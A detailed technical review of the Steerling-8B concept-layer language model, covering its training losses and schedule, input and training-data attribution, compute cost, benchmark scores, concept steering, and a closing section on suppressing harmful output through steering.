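Suppose a chunk has three masked tokens, with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "state elections". The probability that all three lack the concept is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$, so the chunk's value is 0.784. If the chunk has the label, the loss for this concept is $-\ln 0.784 \approx 0.24$. If it doesn't, the loss is $-\ln 0.216 \approx 1.53$.

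One high value at any position is enough to match a label, so the loss would be just as low if the 0.7 were on a comma instead of on "ballot". When a concept is absent, small values add up. In a 150-token chunk with half its tokens masked, a value of 0.01 at each masked position gives $1 - 0.99^{75} \approx 0.53$, so the model has to keep the values for absent concepts very close to zero everywhere.

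The concept loss is very small because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. After the main training stages it was 0.002, compared with 2.72 for the language-modelling loss. The size of a loss doesn't show exactly how strongly it affects training, and Madsen and colleagues did not vary the loss weights in their trials, so it is unclear whether stronger supervision would produce more accurate concepts.

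The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to represent what the labelled concepts leave out. The head's target is $h - \hat{k}^{GT}$, where $\hat{k}^{GT}$ is the sum of the vectors for the concepts marked present in the chunk's labels. The loss is the squared distance between this target and the head's prediction $\hat{u}$, averaged over the masked tokens. In the ballot example, suppose the labels mark "state elections" as present and "fishing" as absent. Then $\hat{k}^{GT}$ is (2, 0), the target is (0.5, 1.0), and the prediction of (0.6, 0.6) has a loss of $0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$. Because the labels describe whole chunks, the calculation subtracts the full "state elections" vector at every masked token, even at words like "the".

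When the unknown head matches its target, the residual is zero only if the known values also match their labels. Madsen and colleagues state the result without this second condition. In the example, the known values don't match their labels, so even a perfect $\hat{u}$ of (0.5, 1.0) would leave a residual of (0.3, −0.2).

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It is a covariance penalty like the one Andersson and colleagues used in their cell model. If the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the values of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ at each masked token, minus their averages, and $d$ is the length of the hidden state, then

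$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{\|\Psi^\top \Phi\|_F^2}{d^2 (|M| - 1)},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $\Psi^\top \Phi$. For four tokens and one dimension, let the known part be 1, 1, −1 and −1. An unknown part with the same values gives $4^2/3 \approx 5.3$, while 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives zero.

As in the cell model, this penalty can miss information stored nonlinearly. Madsen and colleagues chose it because the output layer is also linear, so removing linear overlap is enough to stop the two parts from making duplicate contributions to a logit.

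The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head, training it to capture information that the known concepts don't.

### How the training schedule changes

At the start of training, the concept heads' predictions are little better than random. Madsen and colleagues therefore use teacher forcing, replacing the model's predictions with the correct values for part of the training. One probability sets how often $\hat{k}^{GT}$ replaces $\hat{k}$, and another sets how often the reconstruction target replaces $\hat{u}$. When both are replaced, the two parts add up to exactly $h$, so the output layer can learn from the ordinary hidden state while the heads improve.

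Koh and colleagues' independent training corresponds to full teacher forcing of the known concepts throughout. This guards against leakage, but Steerling-8B has to work without labels once it is in use, so Madsen and colleagues reduce the teacher forcing in stages. The main training run is called pretraining, and a shorter run called mid-training follows it.

| Setting | Pretraining | Mid-training |
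|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.2 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens |
| Typical share of tokens masked | Rises from 20% to 80% | Evenly spread from 5% to 95% |
| Chance of using labelled concepts | Falls from 100% to 50% | Falls from 50% to 0% |
| Chance of using the unknown target | Falls from 100% to 50% | 0% |
| Residual dropout | 10% | 30% |

In a small trial, ending teacher forcing early in pretraining made the known concepts much less meaningful. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens it promotes most. The average rating stayed near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the chance of using labelled concepts fell only to 50%. The language-modelling loss was about the same in both cases.

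Residual dropout sets a randomly chosen part of the residual to zero during training. Because the output layer then receives only part of the residual, training pushes the model to put useful information into the concepts. The push is mild, since most of the residual still reaches the output layer even at a dropout rate of 30%.

The change in masking corrected a mistake from late in pretraining, when masks made up most of each text and scores on some knowledge and reasoning tests fell. The known and unknown concepts also began to overlap in the final third of the run. For mid-training, Madsen and colleagues therefore split the independence loss into two halves, one comparing the known concepts with the unknown ones and the other comparing them with the residual. They also added four short phases that train the model to respond to steering.

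Mid-training also limits each token to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones. (For pretraining, one list of settings in the technical report gives a limit of 16 known concepts, and another gives no limit.) This reduces the number of concept terms in each logit from nearly 135,000 to at most 160, plus the residual. The dropped concepts' contributions move into the residual, so the limit makes an explanation shorter without explaining more of the output. Even 160 concepts is far more than most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study wanted to see, and 128 of the 160 have no label from Atlas.

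### Tracing output to the prompt

The concept breakdown begins at the hidden state, so it can't tell a user which words in the prompt led to a concept. For that, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method from 2017. Let $T_i$ be the vector that represents prompt token $i$ and $T_{\text{mask}}$ the vector for the mask. The method moves from the mask to the token in $S$ small steps and adds up how much each step raises the logit of the output token $y$:

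$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla_{T^{(s)}} \ell_y, \qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}(T_i - T_{\text{mask}}).$$

A high score for "clerk" would mean that replacing a mask with "clerk" made "ballot" more likely. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo also apply the method to a concept value instead of a logit. A user can then trace a path from "clerk" in the prompt through the concept "state elections" to "ballot" in the output.

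The mask is a better starting point than a vector of zeros because the model learned to process masks in training. But training didn't include the vectors between masks and real tokens, so Madsen and colleagues overstate when they describe the whole path as made of states the model was trained on. Replacing a prompt word with a mask and rerunning the model would avoid this problem, and it is also how they define input attribution elsewhere in the report.

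Steerling-8B's developers later fine-tuned a version of the model to follow instructions. They masked parts of the user's messages as well as the model's replies, even though the model only has to write the replies, so that its training would continue to include prompts with masks.

### Finding similar training text

The third kind of attribution finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. While labelling the training text for Atlas, the annotator produced a vector of 1,024 numbers for each chunk. Madsen and colleagues saved these vectors in a compressed index of 808 GB. To look up a chunk of new output, they run it through Steerling-8B and average the model's internal vectors for that chunk. A small translation network converts this average from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and a search of the index returns the training chunks with the closest vectors.

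Madsen and colleagues say that the search measures similarity, not causation. If the model writes a sentence about recounts, the search may return a news story about recounts, but the model might have written the same sentence without seeing that story. Testing this directly would require retraining the model without the story, and they think even the usual approximations would take too much computation at this scale. In its February announcement, Guide Labs had made the stronger claim that this feature traces output to the training data that "drove" it.

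Even as a measure of similarity, the method is less direct than the concept breakdown. Madsen and colleagues argue that retrieval reflects similarity as the model itself represents it if the same encoder produces both the predictions and the search vectors. In the system they built, the index comes from a different model, the annotator, and the translation network has to translate between the two. When they tested accuracy on 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the original among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little damage to the search, but the test didn't involve the translation network or check whether the results were relevant to text that Steerling-8B had written. The public software leaves out this feature, so outsiders can't easily test it.

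## What the concept layer costs in compute and capability

The concept module adds about 4% to Steerling-8B's parameters and about 3% to its training computation. Its effect on the model's abilities is harder to determine, because Madsen and colleagues report no 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the module.

### Parameters and computation

Let $d$ be the length of the hidden state. For each of the $n$ known concepts, the module has $d$ weights that compute the concept value and another $d$ numbers that make up the concept's vector, or $2dn$ in total. The $m$ unknown concepts are cheaper. The module compresses the hidden state to $R$ numbers, computes all $m$ values from those, and expands the result back to length $d$, at a cost of $2dR + Rm$. Steerling-8B has $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 33{,}732$, $m = 101{,}196$ and $R = 256$. In millions of weights used per token, this gives

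$$2dn + 2dR + Rm \approx 276.3 + 2.1 + 25.9 \approx 304.$$

The module stores slightly more than this, about 330 million parameters, because it needs a second table of $Rm$ numbers to build the vectors of the unknown concepts. The compute formula leaves that table out, presumably because only the strongest unknown concepts enter the sum. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* puts the whole model at 8.4 billion parameters, so the module makes up 3.9% of it.

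Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The module therefore needed 1.8 billion operations per token. Steerling-8B as a whole needed about 56 billion per token ($7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations for 1.35 trillion tokens), so the module's share was 3.2%. Labelling the training text took about as much compute again.

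The module also increases memory use. It computes 134,928 concept values per token, more than the 100,281 logits in the output layer. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that makes 553 million values, which take up 1.1 GB at two bytes each if training stores them all until the weight update.

In smaller models the same module takes up a much larger share. The counts below leave out the vectors for the vocabulary's tokens, except in the last row.

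| Network without the module | Concept module | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 74 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 104 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 139 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 208 million | 12% |
| 5.69 billion | 313 million | 5% |
| 8.1 billion (Steerling-8B) | 330 million | 4% |

The module attached to the smallest network is eight times the size of the network itself. A network's size grows with its number of layers times the square of its width $d$, whereas $2dn$ grows only in proportion to the width. Another 52 million of the module's parameters, the two tables for the unknown concepts, don't depend on the width.

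### What a million concepts would cost

Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. That estimate assumes the library stays at 33,732 concepts, but they also hope to expand it to millions. One million known concepts would add 8.2 billion parameters ($2 \times 4{,}096 \times 10^6$) to a model as wide as Steerling-8B, nearly doubling its size. Keeping three unknown concepts for every known one would add another 1.5 billion.

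A wider network could absorb this more easily. Models of this type have roughly $15d^2$ parameters per layer, so one with a width of 16,384 and 100 layers would have about 400 billion. The present library would add 1.2 billion parameters to it, or 0.3%. A million known concepts, with their unknown ones, would add about 34 billion, or 8%. For a network with $L$ layers, the known concepts add a fraction of about

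$$\frac{2dn}{15d^2L} = \frac{2n}{15dL},$$

so the overhead shrinks only if the library grows more slowly than the width times the number of layers.

The module already builds the unknown concepts' vectors from 256 shared ones. Doing the same for the known concepts would reduce the number of parameters needed for a million concepts to about half a billion. But all million vectors would then lie in a 256-dimensional space, so strengthening one concept would also strengthen many others.

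### Comparing models at equal compute

To test whether the module makes a model worse at predicting text, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and causal diffusion models with and without it. For each kind of model, they trained four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving smaller models more text to keep every run within 15% of its budget. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't learn enough from the text and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. They estimated this lowest loss $L^*$ for each budget $C$ and fitted a power law, $L^*(C) = aC^{\alpha}$.

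They also fitted a formula to all the runs together, with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha'}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L_\infty$ is the lower limit that the loss would approach with unlimited model size and training text. The loss on each token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token.

| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Fitted floor |
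|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 |
| Causal diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 |

The diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound, so they are comparable with each other but not with the autoregressive ones.

### Is the penalty small and fixed?

The slopes in the table show that the concept models improve faster with compute than the plain models, by more than the uncertainty in the fits, so the gap shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss relative to the plain model's by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models. This contradicts what Madsen and colleagues wrote when announcing these results, that the concept models have "the same slope and a small constant gap".

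The steeper slope probably reflects the module's shrinking share of the computation, rather than concepts making a model learn better from more compute. The module takes up about 34% of the computation in the diffusion model with 86.5 million parameters, so at a fixed budget that model can be trained on a third less text than a plain one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the share is about 9%. As the share falls, the concept models catch up with the plain ones, which makes their fitted line steeper. Madsen and colleagues similarly suggest that the fixed library is too large for the smallest models. Their tables list the slopes but not the gap that remains once the module's share is negligible, which is what matters for large models.

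The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" described. Budgets for the concept models run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. Budgets for the plain models run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept budget in the sweep, and there is no plain counterpart to compare it with.

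The fits to smaller concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The model reached 2.72 nats, while the formula with a floor predicted 2.61 and a simple power law predicted 2.25. The floor formula's error of 0.11 nats means the model typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected. That is accurate enough to help plan a training run, but because the fits are based on models with the concept module, they don't measure the module's effect on compute or capability.

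Using the same fits to estimate that cost gives an implausible result. The loss floor for plain diffusion models is 2.66 nats, above the 2.61 predicted for Steerling-8B. If both numbers were right, a diffusion model without concepts couldn't match that prediction even with unlimited compute. Concept labels might help a model learn faster, but they shouldn't lower the floor, because the output layer receives the same hidden state with or without the module. The 90% interval for the plain models' floor is 1.95 to 2.84, too wide to determine the cost at 8 billion parameters.

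The diffusion exponents also depend on the method used to estimate the loss. Four methods gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071 for the same plain diffusion models, a wider spread than the difference between models with and without concepts. Madsen and colleagues used one method throughout, so comparing the two kinds of diffusion model is still fair.

More direct evidence comes from Ismail and colleagues, who in December 2025 trained autoregressive and diffusion models in three sizes, each with and without an earlier concept module. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was nearly the same with and without the module throughout training, especially for the larger models. They describe the difference as a modest constant penalty. This suggests that the module reduces accuracy only slightly at the sizes they tried, though these models too were smaller than Steerling-8B.

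### Training without the residual

Madsen and colleagues decided to keep the residual based on a trial that compared versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. Each version was trained on 20 or 30 billion tokens (the technical report gives both figures).

The version without a residual had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other version. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over chance. The version without a residual also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects. Madsen and colleagues couldn't predict how this drop in capability would grow with scale.

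The trial may overstate how much a strict bottleneck has to hurt performance. Both versions built their unknown concepts from 256 shared vectors, while the hidden state had 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, everything the known concepts couldn't represent had to fit into the 256 dimensions those vectors provided. The December 2025 design had no residual either, but it gave each unknown concept its own vector, and Ismail and colleagues found hardly any loss of accuracy. Sharing vectors may have caused much of the damage. A trial with separate vectors and no residual would have tested this.

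Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the version in the trial was trained without a residual. The finished model was trained with one, and random dropout had prepared it to work with part of the residual missing.

### What went wrong in the first run

The main training run used 320 A100 graphics processors for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $320,000, including around $10,000 for the concept module.

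The run reached its planned 1.2 trillion tokens without breaking down, but some benchmark scores were poor. The model's MMLU score peaked about halfway through, then fell by roughly a quarter to 29.8%, where guessing would score 25%. To check whether the heavy masking late in the run was the cause, Madsen and colleagues trained the finished model on another 10 billion tokens in two ways. MMLU rose to 41.6% when masking was spread evenly between light and heavy, and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking on the same text.

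The training text also contained too little mathematics and code, just over 100 billion tokens in total. The model solved 14.0% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K and 4.9% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. The researchers did not run either test regularly during training, so they discovered the weakness only at the end. Training on the extra 10 billion tokens, which included more mathematics, raised the GSM8K score to 32.8% with even masking and 35.5% with heavy masking. The improvement in mathematics therefore came from the data, unlike the recovery on MMLU, which depended on the masking.

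Heavier masking also contributed to the late overlap between known and unknown concepts, as did the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Small trials had revealed neither the overlap nor the fall in MMLU. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradually increasing the masking had looked slightly better than uniform masking. Developers of ordinary language models can copy settings that others have tested at scale. An unusual design lacks such settings, and this disadvantage isn't reflected in its parameter count.

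Mid-training recovered much of the lost capability, raising the average score over seven tests from 32.1% to 42.4%. The model then scored 46.4% on MMLU and 44.4% on GSM8K, but it remained weak at programming, with 8.5% on HumanEval.

### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. They evaluate the base models on seven tests: HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, harder competition mathematics, school science, physical common sense, and working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The fourth column leaves out the two mathematics tests. The last column shows results on a different set of six tests for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

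| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base, seven tests | Base, without mathematics | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 61.8% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | ~2 | 48.2% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | ~2 | 49.3% | 64.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | ~2 | 61.8% | 66.1% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | ~4 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | ~5 | 60.4% | 70.4% | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | ~16 | 60.0% | 71.1% | 55.4% |

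Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the 57.8% average of the six other base models, or 11% lower in relative terms. Madsen and colleagues say it outperforms the models trained with comparable compute. It does outperform LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which also used about twice Steerling-8B's compute, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek because of its mathematics score. It scores 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek, and most of that score comes from mid-training on a collection of mathematics problems. On the five other tests, it trails both models by more than 2 points. After instruction tuning, DeepSeek overtakes it and LLaDA's lead over it grows to 21 points.

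The compute multiples seem too high. Meta trained LLaMA2 7B on 2 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual rough measure, parameters multiplied by tokens, LLaMA2 used about 1.2 times Steerling-8B's compute and LLaMA3 about 11 times. In February, Guide Labs itself had put the range for comparable models at 2 to 10 times.

Nearly all the scores for other models come from reports by their own or other developers, who don't always test in the same way. On the school science test, OLMo 2 scored 79.8% and every other base model scored between 45.9% and 53.2%. This gap is probably due to a different question format as well as a better model.

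The six models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table leaves out newer open models such as Gemma 4 12B and DiffusionGemma (described in Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to DiffusionGemma*). DiffusionGemma would be an especially useful comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it generates text by diffusion. Steerling-8B already trails most of the older models, so it's probably further behind the newer ones.

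### Separating data, diffusion and concepts

LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, since it is about the same size and was also trained to fill in masked text. Steerling-8B scores within 0.2 points of LLaDA on HellaSwag and higher on physical common sense and school science. It scores lower by 10.6 points on ambiguous pronouns, 19.5 on MMLU, 25.9 on GSM8K and 23.4 on competition mathematics.

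This pattern suggests that training data and heavy masking explain much of the gap. If routing text through concepts reduced capability in general, it should also lower the HellaSwag and common-sense scores, but those are fine. Steerling-8B is weakest on tests of the skills that the first run had damaged or neglected. But the two models also differ in their training text, compute and attention pattern, so the comparison can't rule out that the concept module contributed to the gap.

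Diffusion may explain part of the gap with autoregressive models such as LLaMA3. Guide Labs trained an autoregressive model, a standard diffusion model and a causal diffusion model on the same 150 billion tokens. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, and apparently none used concepts. The autoregressive model was the most accurate for any given amount of text. Causal diffusion was slightly less accurate, but closer to the autoregressive model than to standard diffusion. The trend in errors during training suggests that ten times the compute would reduce them by about 16% for the autoregressive model, 15% for causal diffusion and 8% for standard diffusion.

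The module's extra computation can hardly matter at this size, since the fitted exponents imply that spending 3% more compute on a plain model would lower its loss by only about 0.005 nats. If the module noticeably reduces capability, the cause must be what it does during training. The concept loss pushes the hidden states to predict 33,732 labels as well as words, and dropout removes part of the residual. Madsen and colleagues' trials are somewhat reassuring because several changes to the module's settings left the language-modelling loss about the same, but every model in those trials had a concept module.

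Training a plain 8-billion-parameter model on the same text would settle the question, but it would take about another 161,000 GPU-hours. A smaller test would be to train two 3-billion-parameter models, one with the module and one without, on 150 billion tokens each. Together they would need about 9% of Steerling-8B's compute and extend the comparison to roughly ten times the largest budget in the sweep.

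## Steering text by changing its concepts

The concept breakdown explains text that Steerling-8B has already written. Steering uses the same concepts to change what the model writes, without changing the prompt or weights. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with the neutral opening "Things to know before you start". Without steering, the model continued with advice on installing computer games on a Mac. Adding a concept is supposed to make it continue the same opening on any subject in the concept library, such as tenant-landlord law.

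### Adding a concept's direction

The obvious method would be to raise the concept's value in the concept module, much as a radiologist corrects a value in the knee model. Madsen and colleagues intervene earlier in the network instead. They take the learned vector $K_c$ of concept $c$, scale it to length 1, and call the result $e_c$. They then add it, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, to the internal vector at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every layer after it:

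$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad l \ge L_{\text{inj}}.$$

The remaining layers can then respond to the concept and favor words that fit both it and the sentence. But nobody can calculate the result in advance, as they can when changing a concept value. When Madsen and colleagues compare their approach with others, they describe steering as an exact edit to one term of the logit. This description is accurate for changing a concept value, but not for the method they tested.

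The same $\gamma$ can barely affect one concept and overwhelm the text with another, so they calibrate it for each concept:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y \, e_c \cdot W_y}.$$

The denominator is the largest increase in any token's logit from one unit of the direction, and $\tau$ is the target increase, which is the same for all concepts. Suppose one unit raises the most affected token's logit by 2 for "state elections" and by 0.5 for "formal tone". With $\tau = 6$, the strengths are 3 and 12. The formula applies to a single addition just before the output layer, so repeated additions in earlier layers can produce a larger or smaller shift than $\tau$.

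### Removing a concept

A negative $\gamma$ pushes the text away from a concept. Madsen and colleagues combine this with a direct correction to the logits. The simplest correction, plain subtraction, changes each logit $\ell_y$ to $\ell_y - s\,a_y$, where $s$ is the strength of the suppression and $a_y = e_c \cdot W_y$ is the alignment of token $y$ with the concept. This has the unwanted effect of raising the logit of any token whose alignment is negative.

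Take the earlier invented sentence, "The clerk counted every ___", add "receipt" as a third candidate, and suppress "state elections" with $s = 2$:

| Word | Original logit | Alignment | After plain subtraction | After one-sided correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ballot | 5.50 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| receipt | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| trout | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Plain subtraction makes "trout" the most likely word only because its vector points away from the elections concept. The one-sided correction, $\ell_y - s \max(0, a_y)$, lowers the scores of words that express the concept and leaves the others unchanged, so "receipt" is the most likely word. In Steerling-8B itself, plain subtraction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

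The one-sided correction still lowers "ballot" by the same amount in every sentence, even one about a vote for best film. The steering scores from Nguyen and from Madsen and colleagues cover only adding concepts, so it is also hard to say how well suppression works in general.

### Prompting won the first comparison

Nguyen's February test used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes both steered scores as high, but 0.783 is less than half the maximum. The test also did not compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking for the concept in the prompt.

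Madsen and colleagues made that comparison on a late pretraining checkpoint. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. In the prompting condition, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
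| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but prompting scored higher overall because its text was much better. Madsen and colleagues attribute this result to a substantial loss of quality under steering. Compared with unsteered text, however, steering lowered quality by only 0.14 points, while prompting raised it by 0.48, perhaps because a stated topic gave the model something to write about.

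The more serious problem was that about a third of the concepts never activated. Their values stayed near zero throughout the text, however strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions. These concepts tended to be the less frequent ones.

The model could already split every logit exactly into concept contributions, and the tokens that its concepts promoted mostly matched their names, but neither property made the concepts work as controls. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which never included added concept vectors and so never trained the model to respond to them sensibly.

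This failure can occur because the concept module uses one set of weights to compute a concept's value from the hidden state and a separate vector to represent the concept in the output. Pretraining did nothing to align the two. If the weights are (0, 3) and the vector is (1, 0), for example, adding any amount of the vector to the hidden state leaves the value unchanged. The added vector would still reach the output layer, but as part of the residual, so a text could turn to elections without any increase in "state elections" in the breakdown.

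### Training the model to respond

The chunk-level Atlas labels can't show the model where an added concept should have an effect, so for mid-training Madsen and colleagues prepared about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens. In four short phases, they added a concept's vector at the masked positions that carried its label and trained the model with two extra losses:

- The respond loss is $-\ln k_c$, averaged over those positions, where $k_c$ is the concept's value. A value of 0.01 costs 4.6 and a value of 0.9 costs 0.1, so the model learns to register the concept it has been given.
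- The express loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the total probability of the words most characteristic of the concept, chosen by the same lift measure as in the naming study. If "ballot", "recount" and similar words together have a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. At 0.5 it is 0.7.

Training retained the language-modelling loss to keep the text coherent and dropped the usual concept, reconstruction and independence losses. Each phase went through the labelled tokens once, for roughly 1.6 billion tokens in total, or about 1% of mid-training.

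To isolate the effect, the researchers ran a 10-billion-token version of mid-training with and without the steering phases.

| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run, with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training, with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

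The steering phases barely reduced capability. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 52.0% without them and 51.9% with them, and no benchmark score changed by more than 1.6 points.

Their benefit is modest. Both losses aim to make the concept appear, but the concept score rose by only 0.04, compared with 0.15 for quality. About 40% of the improvement over the pretrained model came without any steering phases. Madsen and colleagues report that the trained model activates a target concept after a single addition, but they don't give a new figure for the concepts that fail to respond.

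The full run scored lower than the short one, possibly because it used a different mix of text. The schedule may also have contributed, since all four steering phases came near the start and were followed by well over 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Later instruction tuning also left out the steering losses, so the instruction-tuned model may respond less well to steering.

The full run's score of 1.148 also remains just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the mid-trained model. That score would probably be higher, because the model had become more capable in general and had seen text containing instructions.

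The combined score slightly overstates how well steering works, because it averages the concept and quality scores over all texts before combining them. If half the texts were fluent but off-topic, scoring 0 for concept and 2 for quality, and the other half were on-topic gibberish, scoring 2 for concept and 0 for quality, the combined score would be 1 even though every text had failed. Combining the two scores for each text before averaging avoids this. By that measure, steering improved from 0.843 to 0.963.

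### Steering ordinary models

Researchers can also find steering directions in a model that has no concept layer. A simple method, difference-in-means, takes the average internal vector for texts that express a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. Madsen and colleagues argue that such directions are only estimates, whereas Steerling-8B's concept vectors are parameters that the model uses.

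Their test follows *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares steering methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *AxBench* covers 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Its scores also run from 0 to 2, but they include a third component, whether the text still answers the user's request. This makes them stricter than Steerling-8B's scores, so only the ranking of the methods is worth comparing.

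| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting also scored highest here. The best single direction was one Wu and colleagues trained for both steering and detection. Probes, which they trained only to detect concepts, were among the best at detection but scored 0.098 at steering.

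Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the sparse autoencoders had scored badly in earlier work because of poor labels. They matched autoencoder units to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Steering with these units improved on the earlier autoencoder results and came close to the LoRA score, but scored below prompting.

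Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's internal vectors. They found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every token. They then trained a direction for each layer, and a small function that sets its strength at each token, to reproduce the changes a prompt would cause. On one layer's set of concepts, this outscored prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

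Built-in concept vectors therefore haven't been shown to steer text better than directions trained afterwards for that purpose. They may be more convenient, since Steerling-8B has 33,732 named directions ready to use, while Heyman and Vandeputte train on 72 examples for each new concept. But Wu and colleagues have released trained directions for 16,000 concepts, so a large library doesn't require a special architecture.

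Steering may also be harder for a user to override than a prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that trained directions for suppressing a concept kept working under hostile prompts that made written instructions fail. Nguyen makes a similar case for Steerling-8B but doesn't test it.

### An outside test on medical cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes by overwriting concept values. The model read descriptions of patients and had to recognise which patients needed urgent attention. It missed 85 of the 132 hazards in the cases written by physicians. For each case, the researchers overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with its type of hazard.

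The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference was not significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits merely disturbed the text.

This result counts against repairing errors through concepts, but it is weaker evidence about steering in general. The model could hardly do the task to begin with, as it had only a 36% chance of catching a hazard and raised false alarms in 16 of 68 harmless cases. The researchers also apparently drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities. Redrawing the answers with the same chance of catching a hazard would have produced about 30 corrections and 30 losses on average, close to what the random concepts produced. The researchers also replaced values in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues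 trained the model to respond to vectors added in earlier layers.

### Suppressing harmful output

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using steering to make a model safer. Developers usually respond to harmful output by collecting examples of better behaviour and training the model on them. With Steerling-8B, they could instead look up which concepts were active in the harmful text and suppress them. They could also record the concept values that accompany a refusal and impose them when a harmful request arrives.

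Guide Labs tested a combination of the two on prompts from WildGuard, a public dataset that includes harmful requests. The share of prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 80% to 29%. For comparison, a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples, gave harmful responses more often. But because that was a different model, some or all of the difference may come from the model rather than the method.

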